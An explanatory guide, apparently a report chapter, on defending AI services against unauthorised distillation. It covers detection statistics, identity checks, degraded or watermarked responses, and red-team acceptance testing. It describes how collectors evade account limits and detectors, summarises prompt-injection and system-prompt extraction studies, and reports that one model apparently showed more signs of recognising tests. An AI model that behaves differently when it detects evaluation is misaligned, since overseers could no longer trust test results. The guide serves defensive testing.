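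A collector can avoid this by giving each program its own account. When limits on each account were tight and the collector could run few programs at once, this cut its throughput to between 55 and 61 per cent. Account limits are therefore worth keeping even though a proxy network can get around them, because they slow down a collector that hides this way. But Khilar also found that a legitimate company spreading one job over several of its own accounts produces the same timing as a campaign, so timing can show that accounts belong together but not that anyone is copying the model. Both of Khilar's papers are single-author preprints, and other researchers should repeat the tests on a provider's own logs.

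### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when extraction is rare. Suppose an endpoint receives ten million requests, 1,000 of which are extraction attempts. The detector catches 90 per cent of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest requests:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction attempts | 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest requests | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |

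Only 900 of the 10,899 alarms are real, or about one in twelve. In general:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the share of requests that are extraction attempts, d is the detection rate, and f is the false positive rate. Catching every attempt would barely help, because only 1,000 of 10,999 alarms would then be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent instead would raise the share of alarms that are real to 47 per cent. Anthropic's reported false positive rate of below 0.1 per cent for its October classifiers therefore doesn't show what share of the requests they blocked were extraction attempts.

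An operator shouldn't ban a customer over one flag, but several flags on one account are much stronger evidence. Suppose the honest requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each. If the false alarms are independent, an honest account has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one flag, but only about a 7 in 100 million chance of getting five. Requiring five flags before a ban would probably catch no honest accounts. A collector who made 100 attempts from one account would get about 90 flags.

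The collector can avoid the rule by spreading the 1,000 attempts over 250 accounts. Each account then makes only four attempts, too few to get five flags from those attempts alone. To detect this, the operator has to add up the flags for the whole group. Suppose each account also sends 96 ordinary requests as cover. The group sends 25,000 requests and gets about 924 flags, while honest users sending the same number would get about 25.

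Combining evidence across accounts works only if the operator has linked the right ones. False alarms also aren't independent, since a researcher whose normal work resembles extraction may set off the same one a hundred times. Linking her account to her colleagues' would make the case against all of them look stronger. Someone should therefore read a sample of the requests before the operator bans a group.

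Khilar also suggests an experiment in which the operator slows down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also gave a false alarm 82 to 98 per cent of the time for an honest team whose software switched accounts automatically. The delays would also inconvenience any honest customers in the group, so the operator needs fairly good evidence before starting.

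### Identity checks and shared warnings

Identity checks make banned accounts harder to replace. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide that proof. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against the whole operation at once. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often.

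Even a good identity check only shows who opened the account. Anthropic found that criminals had used a company's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company could have passed any identity check. Customers should protect their keys, and operators should look for sudden changes in how a verified account behaves.

The shop can limit questions without checking identity documents. It could allow anyone ten questions a day, and allow 30 to customers who have received an order. To get the larger allowance on 50 accounts, a rival would have to place and receive 50 orders, although it could then return the goods.

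Collectors also move between companies, so each company may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic says that after giving up on Claude Fable's cyber skills, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing suspicious activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell several companies' models. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI passed its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels.

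Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly identifies a university laboratory as a distiller and the others copy its decision, the laboratory may lose access to every leading model at once. Competitors also shouldn't agree on which customers to refuse. It would be safer for them to share repeated prompt templates and known proxy addresses, without customers' names or conversations, and for each to check its own logs before acting.

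### The costs to honest users

Finding patterns across accounts requires analysing everyone's requests, including those of customers the operator has no reason to suspect. Khilar warns that pooling all users' queries can create new ways for private information to leak. The shop can reduce the risk by comparing messages automatically, deleting the comparison data after a fixed period, and letting staff open conversations only after an alarm.

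Relays also expose people who never chose to deal with the company doing the monitoring. While investigating Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, Anthropic found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords in the relayed requests. Many of the senders thought they were using a different company's model. Anthropic described some of their work in a public report, without naming them. Its case against the relays depends partly on such details, but Anthropic could have made much of that case with fewer of them.

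Researchers are especially likely to look like collectors. To test whether an agent treats customers differently according to their names, a researcher might send the same complaint 5,000 times at a steady rate, changing only the name. The operator can let researchers register such studies in advance and give them a separate allowance. The shop should also let business customers, such as the retailer who resells its boots, request a higher limit before they reach the ordinary one.

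Regional rules can exclude people who have no interest in distillation. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists may have broken these rules, but using a proxy doesn't show that they were copying Claude. Anthropic may have legal or security reasons to exclude them, but it should count them separately from distillers when it reports how many accounts it has banned.

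The shop has no such regional rules, and a customer may use a proxy for privacy or while travelling. It should treat a proxy as one sign among several. If it suspends her account, it should tell her why and let her ask staff to review the decision. She has only 30 days to return her boots, so she also needs a way to request the return while the shop investigates.

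## Altering responses to suspected scrapers

When the shop suspects that an account belongs to a collector, it could suspend the account, ask the customer for proof of identity, delay its replies, or send her worse answers without telling her. Some of these responses do much more harm than others if the suspicion is wrong.

### How much evidence each response needs

Let p be the probability that the account belongs to a collector, B what the shop gains by responding if it does, and H the harm of responding if it doesn't. On average, a response gains pB and costs (1 − p)H, so it is worthwhile when:

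p > H / (H + B)

Suppose stopping one of the rival's accounts is worth $20 to the shop. Asking an honest customer to enter a code from her phone takes about 20 cents' worth of her time. Refusing her question costs $5, because she will ask a member of staff instead, and banning her loses $180 in future profit. The shop should ask for the code when p is above 1 per cent, refuse above 20 per cent, and ban above 90 per cent. In the earlier example where one alarm in twelve was real, a single alarm made p about 8 per cent, which justifies asking for a code but not refusing to answer.

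| Response | What a wrongly suspected customer loses | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output to help prove copying later | Nothing she would notice | None, since the shop can mark every reply |
| Ask for verification | A minute and some privacy | One alarm |
| Slow down | Time | Alarms that recur over several days |
| Shorten replies | Explanations | Several different signs |
| Refuse | The answer, until staff help her | Several alarms, or a request that plainly asks for protected material |
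| Serve a weaker model | Accuracy | Strong evidence that staff have reviewed |
| Change the output so that it trains a student badly | Clarity, and perhaps accuracy | Near certainty |
| Ban | The whole service | Near certainty, and a way to appeal |

Short delays achieve little. Five extra seconds per reply would add about 14 hours to the rival's collection of 10,000 replies, but only 17 minutes if 50 accounts shared the work. Shorter replies hinder a collector more. The collector would learn that the refund for the socks is $10 but not why, though an honest customer would lose that explanation too.

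### What the American agencies recommend

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation to make the collected data less useful. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a company can vary its responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct information by a different route, or make the style inconsistent. It can also switch suspects to a less capable model without telling them. The agencies want companies to tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model.

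Accounts of the advisory differ on how sure a company should be before it acts. The agencies' summary refers to "suspected" attempts. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) and CyberInsider both describe the changes as meant for "high-confidence" malicious requests. Help Net Security separates suspected from confirmed campaigns but reports unannounced changes for both. An operator should wait for high confidence, because a suspicion based on one alarm is usually wrong.

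According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies favor secrecy because a distiller who learns of a switch to a weaker model can find a way around it. The advisory says Chinese companies already reroute their requests automatically when a provider blocks one route.

The recommended changes also carry different risks. A correct answer in an odd style harms nobody, but a collector can undo this by having another model rewrite all the answers in one style. A different correct line of reasoning is also safe for the customer, but a student model can still learn from it. Limiting the reasoning or switching to a weaker model would probably hurt a collector more, but either can produce wrong answers.

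Some companies appear to use such measures already. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, Google said in a September report that it had successfully deployed countermeasures that make extracted information less useful. Google also said that some extraction campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* says that Claude Fable 5 hides how it reached an answer and is deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation.

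### Antidistillation sampling

Ideally, an altered response would still help a reader but have no value for training. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) tried to achieve this in *Antidistillation Sampling* by changing how a model chooses each token of its reasoning trace.

The operator doesn't know which student model a collector will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It picks a task to protect, such as solving maths problems, and measures the proxy's loss on that task. The gradient of this loss, g, is the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights would increase the loss fastest. The operator computes g once and saves two versions of the proxy, the original with weights θ and a slightly worse one with weights θ + εg, where ε is a very small number.

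For every possible next token x, the operator compares the probabilities that the two versions give it:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

If Δ(x) is positive, the worse version assigns the token a higher probability than the original does. Training on that token would then move the proxy towards the worse version and increase its loss on the task. The formula estimates this effect for every token in the vocabulary after running each version of the proxy once. Without it, the operator would have to simulate a training step for each token and test the proxy after each step.

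The teacher then chooses its next token with a probability proportional to:

exp( log p(x; teacher) / τ + λΔ(x) )

The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets how strongly the operator favours harmful tokens. Suppose the teacher is explaining a refund and can continue with one of three words. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the adjustment might look like this:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Δ | Adjusted probability |
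|---|---|---|---|
| so | 60% | −1 | 38% |
| because | 30% | 1 | 52% |
| perhaps | 10% | 0 | 10% |

"Because" was already a plausible choice, so a reader would hardly notice the change. The damage to a student model comes from hundreds of such choices in each trace.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They tested them on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. With the right λ, the teacher still answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly, while the student did worse than it had before distillation. Raising the temperature could have the same effect on the student, but the teacher's accuracy then fell to 20 per cent.

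The proxy and the student came from different companies, which is encouraging because a real operator would have to choose a proxy without knowing the student model. But the method adds a lot of computation when the teacher is small. Running a 3-billion-parameter proxy twice per token takes nearly as much computation as running the 7-billion-parameter teacher once. The extra computation would matter less for a very large teacher.

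Altering a response can also make the explanation worse even when the final answer is correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch to another language in the middle of its reasoning, although the question was in English. A customer who reads the trace to check the answer would find it much less useful, and a collector could filter out such traces.

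The protection may not last through further training either. In their study of how reinforcement learning defeats distillation defences, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three values of λ, from 0.0316 to 0.18. Their student was a smaller model from the same Qwen family as the proxy, which should have favoured the defence. As with traces rebuilt from summaries, a student that performs very poorly after imitation may still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

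### Rewriting the trace afterwards

An operator can instead let the model finish its reasoning and then change the text. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a language model rewrite the trace, with an instruction to make it harder to learn from. The original model has already reached its answer, so the rewriting doesn't have to affect it.

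For the returned socks, a rewritten trace could read, "She paid $90 and keeps goods worth $80, so refund $10." Every statement is true, but it omits the original trace's check on the discount. A student trained on many such traces could learn to subtract without checking whether a discount still applies.

The best version of this method reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, more than earlier defences. This is the largest reduction, so operators should expect a smaller one on their own tasks. More capable students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the corrupted reasoning better. If this pattern holds for much larger models, the defence would work best against the AI companies that the agencies accuse.

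A collector may still notice that something is wrong with the traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats this as a contest between operator and collector, in which the operator tries to do damage without being caught. Its method changes only a few influential parts of each trace and keeps the rest coherent, so the collector has less to find.

None of these methods would help the shop much, because its endpoint doesn't return reasoning traces. Its typical reply is "Yes, you have 18 days left", which leaves almost nothing to change except the facts. The methods suit a company that wants to show customers its model's reasoning, but Javaheri and colleagues' results are a reason for even that company to combine them with other limits.

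### Marks that survive training

A watermark can help an operator show later that somebody trained a model on an agent's replies, though it doesn't prevent the training. One common type alters the choice of words. For each token, the operator's software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two random halves, called green and red, and makes the green tokens slightly more probable. Readers don't notice the change, but a student model trained on enough of this text also learns to prefer green tokens.

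To test a suspected student, the operator collects n tokens of its output and counts the green ones, G. A model that never saw the mark should choose green about half the time, so the operator computes:

z = (G − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If the tokens are independent, an innocent model has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring above 4. The more often the student chooses green tokens, the less text the test needs. If it chooses them 60 per cent of the time, 400 tokens are enough for a score of 4. At 52 per cent the test needs 10,000 tokens, or 200 replies of 50 tokens each, and at 51 per cent it needs 40,000.

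The student's preference also depends on how much of its training data was marked. If a collector mixes the marked replies with an equal amount of unmarked text, the preference might fall from 2 percentage points above chance to 1. The operator would then need four times as much of the student's output to reach the same score. The shop can query its rival's public agent only as often as the rival allows, so it may be unable to prove a weak mark.

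Paraphrasing weakens the mark in the same way. The test depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it loses evidence wherever the collector's software changes either token in a pair. A light rewrite that leaves half the pairs intact might again quadruple the output needed, while a thorough rewrite or a translation could erase the mark. Rewriting costs the collector money and may introduce mistakes, but both drawbacks are small compared with the cost of training a large model.

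*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* puts a watermark in the model's reasoning traces. In its tests, a few questions were enough to detect the mark reliably in a student model, with almost no false alarms. But a provider that hides its traces can't mark students this way unless collectors extract the traces.

The shop could use a simpler mark, because its app turns the model's decision and reason into a sentence. Suppose it has 20 standard reasons, writes two equally natural sentences for each, and uses a secret key to pick which one to use. If the rival's agent later matched the shop's choice for all 20 reasons, the odds of a coincidence would be about one in a million. The rival could avoid the mark by rewriting the sentences, but it would have to suspect that they were marked.

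A positive test shows that marked text reached the student, but not how it got there. The text might have come from a web page that quoted the shop's agent, just as the Claude text in Kimi K3 might have come from web pages that quoted Claude. The shop could trace a leak by giving each customer's account its own key, but it would then have to run 5,000 tests, one for each account. If each test had a 1 in 30,000 chance of a false match, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that at least one innocent account matched, so the shop would need a much higher score before accusing anyone.

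### Who pays for a silent mistake

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that each false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and can't know it. A customer who asks a single question has nothing to compare the answer with, while a collector has thousands of answers and can easily check them. Suppose the normal model answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly and the weaker one 70 per cent. Someone who sent 100 of these questions through a suspected account and another 100 through a clean one would almost certainly see the difference. The advisory says Chinese companies already run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so silent degradation may deceive honest customers for longer than it deceives the collectors it targets.

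Altering responses can harm the wrong people even when the operator has correctly identified a scraper. If Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude's answers to the requests that Moonshot relayed for its customers, some people who had nothing to do with distillation would have relied on those weaker answers. A weakened agent may also choose the wrong tool or enter the wrong refund amount, so an operator should never degrade a model that can take actions.

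Altered responses can also harm customers who distil with permission, because their traffic can look the same as an unauthorised campaign. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "particularly challenging" to counter unauthorised distillation without discouraging the permitted kind. A company that paid for training data and received poisoned traces might discover the problem only after its own model failed.

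Altered responses can also mislead evaluators. Suppose a researcher measures how often a model gives dangerous instructions, and the true figure is 60 per cent. If the provider's detector mistakes half her requests for distillation and sends them to a weaker model that gives such instructions 20 per cent of the time, she will report 40 per cent. The agencies' advice to inform evaluators would prevent this error only for those the provider knows about. It would not help a student working alone or an auditor testing the service as an ordinary customer. At a minimum, the provider should let any researcher register, and it should record which model answered each request so that it can correct mistaken results.

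Secrecy also makes ordinary faults harder to explain. Search Engine Journal's article speculates that false results reaching programs that track Google search rankings might be part of Google's defence against distillation, though Google hasn't confirmed this. Once companies admit to secretly altering some answers, customers have reason to wonder whether a bad answer was deliberate.

The best argument for not telling suspected scrapers they have been detected is that an open refusal shows a collector what the detector looks for. If one question gets an answer and a slightly different one gets a refusal, the collector can compare them and adjust. As an indication of how often providers confront collectors, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week.

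An operator can refuse openly without revealing how its detector works. It can use the same general message for every refusal, and it can restrict a whole group of accounts at once, some days after the request that exposed them. The collector then can't easily tell which request caused the restriction, though the scraping continues in the meantime. Open refusals also help the operator find its mistakes. If 1 per cent of 10,000 refusals were wrong, 100 honest customers would have a reason to complain, and the operator could use their complaints to improve the detector. If the operator silently altered its responses instead, few of those customers would complain, and it could miss many false positives.

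Secrecy would need to have a large benefit to outweigh these drawbacks. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone, including ones that make the copied models worse, are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

Suppose the shop wrongly flags 50 honest customers as suspected scrapers. If it refuses their questions, they ask the staff instead, which costs the shop $5 each, or $250 in total. If it secretly gives them a weaker model, and the model tells one in five that they can't return boots they were entitled to return, ten customers lose $80 each, or $800 in total. The secret change shifts the cost from the shop to customers who did nothing wrong, and it may also breach the shop's promise to accept returns within 30 days.

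The shop could keep answering suspected accounts' questions about their own orders as accurately as usual, but refuse hypothetical questions. The refusal might read, "We can only answer questions about your orders at the moment. Our staff can help with anything else." An honest customer could still find out whether she can return her boots, while the rival's accounts would get no answers to save because they have never ordered anything.

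## Testing whether the limits work

The shop doesn't yet know whether its trimmed responses, repaired order tool, volume limits and rules for suspicious accounts work. It can find out with an acceptance test, which a system must pass before release. A tester plays the collector, and the shop compares what she obtains with limits it wrote down beforehand.

### Describing the attacker

Another auditor should be able to repeat the test from its written description. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing defences against distillation, specifies an attacker that can send any prompt to the provider's API, owns a student model and the computers to train it, and wants the student to score as high as possible on chosen benchmarks. This attacker is deliberately naive. It sends each prompt once and trains on the replies without removing the wrong ones, so a defence that fails against it would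 also fail against a cleverer attacker. Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a defence, because a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

The shop's description might look like this:

| Part of the test | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Access | An ordinary customer's, plus a written account of the defences |
| Accounts | 50, two of which have bought something |
| Query budget | 3,000 attempts through each route, within 30 days |
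| Goals | Other customers' orders, the system prompt, and a working copy of the agent's behaviour |
| Pass marks | Fixed and dated before the first query |

The attacker's query budget can greatly change a test's result. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how well models resist prompt injection. The most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66 per cent at the largest budget. A buyer can learn very little from either figure without knowing the budget.

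The tester must also be free to change her methods when one fails. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). None withstood strong attacks adapted to its design. Human testers succeeded in every scenario they tried, while a fixed list of attacks succeeded in none. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several developers had claimed success after trying only some of the known attacks, or without trying any designed for their own defence. The shop should therefore hire a person as well as running a script, and tell her how the defences work, because a real collector could discover much of this with more time.

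She should test all seven routes in the shop's inventory. Tom's Hardware reported that some of the activity in OpenAI's July case went through other companies' services.

Volume limits should be tested separately from the order tool. If the shop bans the tester's accounts after 40 queries, she learns that the ban works but not whether the tool would have revealed data it shouldn't in the next 2,960. The shop should first switch off the limits for her accounts while she tests the tool, then switch them on and record how much she collects before anyone notices. The staff who watch for scraping shouldn't know when the second run begins.

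The shop also needs its supplier's permission. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, forbid trying to extract protected reasoning or using its models' outputs to build a substitute for them. A small student model that the shop deletes after the test is probably not a substitute. But an audit can look like theft in the supplier's logs, so the supplier might suspend the shop's agent during a working day.

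### A measure for each target

**Unauthorised fields.** The shop has already listed which fields each route may return. Software can compare every saved response with that list and count the kinds of field that should not be there. It can't recognise a staff note that the agent has reworded, which is one reason to plant records.

A **planted record** is an invented record that the operator puts among the real ones and can recognise if it leaks. The shop creates 100 orders for 20 test customers and never gives the tester those customers' logins. Each order contains a name and a supplier price that appear nowhere else, and a staff note with an odd fact that would still be recognisable in a paraphrase or a French translation, such as that the customer returned the boots in a violin case. The shop measures the share of the 100 orders that the tester recovers per thousand queries.

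The shop should scatter the planted orders among the real ones. If they had consecutive order numbers, a tester who found one could find the rest by counting up, and the result would exaggerate the leak. The planted orders should also include gifts, cancelled orders and orders from closed accounts, because a programmer may have forgotten the permission check for one of these. The shop has to plant records in every copy of the database, including the one behind the test deployment, and stop its warehouse from shipping the planted orders.

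To measure how much of the system prompt the agent reveals, the shop can divide the prompt into separate rules, say 20, and count how many the tester states correctly. Counting matching words is a poor measure because a rival can use a rule in any wording. If the published returns policy already contains eight of the 20 rules, anyone can score 40 per cent without sending a query, so only a higher score shows that the agent revealed something.

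**Behaviour.** To measure copying, the tester trains two students from the same open model. Both learn from the published returns policy, and one also learns from 10,000 of the agent's permitted replies. Staff write 500 new questions about returns, with the correct decisions, and the tester compares the scores:

gain = score with the agent's replies − score without them

If the students score 84 and 71 per cent on 500 questions, the gain is 13 percentage points. Chance could move the difference by about five points either way, so this gain is probably real, but a gain of three points might not be.

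The tester should train the student as well as a determined collector would. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, 2026) compared passive students with adaptive ones, which give more weight to the examples that help them most. On two sets of maths problems, adaptive students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability from defended outputs than passive tests had suggested. Expensive defences also lost much of their apparent lead over a cheap one, so an operator that tests only with a passive student may pay for protection it doesn't get. The tester should also try reinforcement learning, since Javaheri and colleagues found that it can undo a defence that looks strong when the student is trained by imitation alone.

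### The shop's results

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Measure | Before the repairs | After the repairs | After fixing the public API | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of unauthorised field returned | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted orders recovered per 1,000 queries | 62% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules in the system prompt recovered | 90% | 60% | 60% | None that the shop lists as secret |
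| Student's gain | 24 points | 13 points | 13 points | Under 20 points |
| Legitimate requests refused | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.6% | At most 1% |
| Customers' tasks completed | 92% | 88% | 91% | At least 90% |
| Typical time to a full reply | 2.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 2.6 seconds | At most 3 seconds |
| Partners' integrations that failed | 0 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 |

Before the repairs, the tester recovered 62 of the 100 planted orders in her first thousand queries. Since the planted orders are spread among the 40,000 real ones, she probably obtained about 62 per cent of the real orders too, or 24,800. Allowing for chance, the true number would be between about 21,000 and 29,000.

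After the repairs, she got nothing through the customer app, but she got four planted orders through the public API, which still used an old copy of the order tool. The API also returned the two unauthorised fields, the supplier price and the staff note, so a test of the app alone would have missed these leaks.

At the end, the tester could still recover 12 of the 20 rules in the system prompt. The shop accepts this because eight of them are public and the other four concern tone and when to call staff. The prompt no longer contains the conditions for offering vouchers. The student's gain can't fall to zero, because the agent has to tell customers whether they can return their boots. The pass mark of 20 points is a business judgement about how much help to a rival the shop will tolerate.

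### What a clean result proves

In the last run, the tester made 3,000 attempts through each route and recovered no orders. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

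(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, it gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the leak rate. If the true rate were higher, the tester would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a leak. But at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a collector who made 10,000 attempts would still expect about ten successes.

The bound applies to each route separately. If the tester had divided 3,000 attempts equally among the seven routes, each would have had about 430, with a bound of 0.7 per cent.

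The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If the tester writes 30 prompts and sends each one 100 times, she may learn little from the repetitions. The result could be closer to 30 attempts than to 3,000, which would put the bound at about 10 per cent. The bound also doesn't cover methods she never tried. She can't conclude from a clean result on 3,000 English prompts that the agent would resist a prompt hidden in an uploaded photograph.

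The number of planted orders also limits what the test can detect. If a fault exposed 3 per cent of the shop's orders, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that it exposed none of the 100 planted ones. A tester who recovers no planted orders therefore cannot rule out a fault that exposes up to about 1,200 real orders, however many queries they send. Planting 1,000 orders would reduce that figure to about 120.

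The shop must also report every run. If the true leak rate is 0.1 per cent, a single run of 3,000 attempts has a 5 per cent chance of finding no leaks, but the chance that at least one of five runs finds none is 23 per cent. A shop that repeats the test without fixing anything and reports only the best result can eventually pass by luck.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test similar to one with planted records. The researchers put secrets in a model's instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer, so a test that stopped at ten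 rounds would have missed part of what it leaked.

Only output filtering prevented every leak, and it was tested against 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.02 per cent, but the rule assumes independent attempts, and an adaptive attacker builds each attempt on earlier ones. Filtering is also easier when the developer knows exactly which few secrets to look for. The shop's filter would have to recognise the contents of thousands of staff notes in any wording, so the shop shouldn't expect the same result from a filter alone.

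### OpenAI's adaptive test of November 2026

OpenAI, a much larger company, published the results of its own test on 20 November. It attacked the protected reasoning its models had generated while answering an earlier prompt. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

OpenAI ran the test itself, using six AI models as attackers. The models had access only to what an outside user can see, and they changed their methods according to the replies. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports results pooled across the six. The models also attacked the reasoning behind the current prompt, and the success rate of those attacks fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

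A collector would choose whichever attack works better, so 0.9 per cent is the more useful figure for the new model. The averages may also understate the strongest attacker's success rate. If all six attackers made the same number of attempts and only one ever succeeded, that attacker's success rate would be 5.4 per cent. If each of the 16,000 extraction requests in the July campaign counted as one attack, a 0.9 per cent success rate would yield 144 traces and a 54.0 per cent rate would yield 8,640. By this measure, the improvement is large even if the true rate is several times what OpenAI reports.

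OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the test can't show what caused the improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing GPT-6 Astra with the updated safeguards, some of which it has begun to apply to that model. Neither 日本時事新聞 nor OKdiario gives the number of attempts behind the averages, which a reader would need to calculate a bound. The test used only automated attackers, but Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that people find attacks that software misses.

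The new model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to OpenAI's system card, its published account of a model's tests and risks, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that detects a test might guard its reasoning more carefully than it would with a real collector. The shop can reduce this risk by mixing the tester's prompts with ordinary questions. The risk matters less for the order tool, because the database checks permission however the model behaves.

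OpenAI measured only the extraction of hidden reasoning. It used a separate transfer study to examine how well a student would learn from the answers and summaries that users can still see. The extraction test also didn't cover the shop's own order tool or system prompt. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests that the new safeguards wrongly block.

### Measuring the cost to honest users

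An agent that refused every request would pass every leak test, so the shop should also send legitimate requests to the same version of the agent during the same test and set pass marks for them.

In the invented example, staff collected 3,000 such requests and wrote down what a good result would be for each. Most were ordinary, but they included some that a defence might mistake for scraping, such as a customer who asks for the exact wording of the returns policy and a partner who checks 40 products overnight. Staff sent the same requests before and after the repairs, so a worse score couldn't be due to harder questions.

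The repairs raised refusals from 0.2 to 2.4 per cent, mainly because the output filter blocked quotations from the published policy. After the shop narrowed the filter, refusals fell to 0.6 per cent. Three partners' programs had also stopped working because they used document identifiers that the shop had removed, and the shop fixed this by providing links to the public policy pages.

Counting only refusals understates the harm, since an agent can answer a customer and still fail to help. The shop therefore also counts completed tasks, such as a customer receiving the right refund. It should record the slowest response times as well as the median, because a check that adds ten seconds to one reply in fifty barely changes the median but annoys the customers who wait.

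The rule of three also applies to refusals. To support a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, like the one Anthropic reports, an operator would need about 3,000 independent legitimate requests with no wrongful refusals.

Some problems appear only in long conversations, such as the loss of earlier reasoning when a developer's software shortens old messages. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and to use OpenAI's compression feature when a conversation gets too long. Testing only single questions would miss this problem, so the shop should also test conversations of 20 or 30 messages and compare their cost as well as their answers.

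### When to test again

A passing result applies to the system the tester attacked. The shop should test again when it changes any of these:

| Change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | The new one may follow a collector's instructions more readily |
| Tool | An update may drop the permission check or add a confidential field |
| Data source | Internal documents may enter the retrieval store |
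| Reseller | The new company may lack protections that the old one had |
| Response format | The app may start to receive tool results or unchecked text again |

A newer model isn't always safer. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and partly fixed this before release by adjusting what the models refuse. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the shop should send a small set of test queries every day and investigate if the replies change.

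The full test is too expensive to repeat for every small update. OpenAI recommends saving successful attacks and trying them again whenever the defences change. They can show that a fault has returned, but the shop's developers will have designed their fixes to stop these attacks, so passing is weak evidence that the agent can resist new ones. After any change listed in the table, the tester should also get time to invent attacks against the new version.

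Good records make the next test easier to compare with the last one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found comparison with earlier work difficult because other researchers' attacks were hard to reproduce. The records include working attacks and parts of the system prompt, so the shop should restrict access to them. It should keep:

- the dated test description, with its pass marks
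- the list of routes, and the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and filters on the day
- the planted records and where the shop put them
- every query and raw response, including those from failed and abandoned runs
- the tester's programs and all successful attacks
- the students' training data, settings and scores
- the legitimate requests, with refusals, completed tasks, delays and broken integrations
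- each fault, its repair and the result of the retest
- the name of the person who accepted any fault that remains, and the reason
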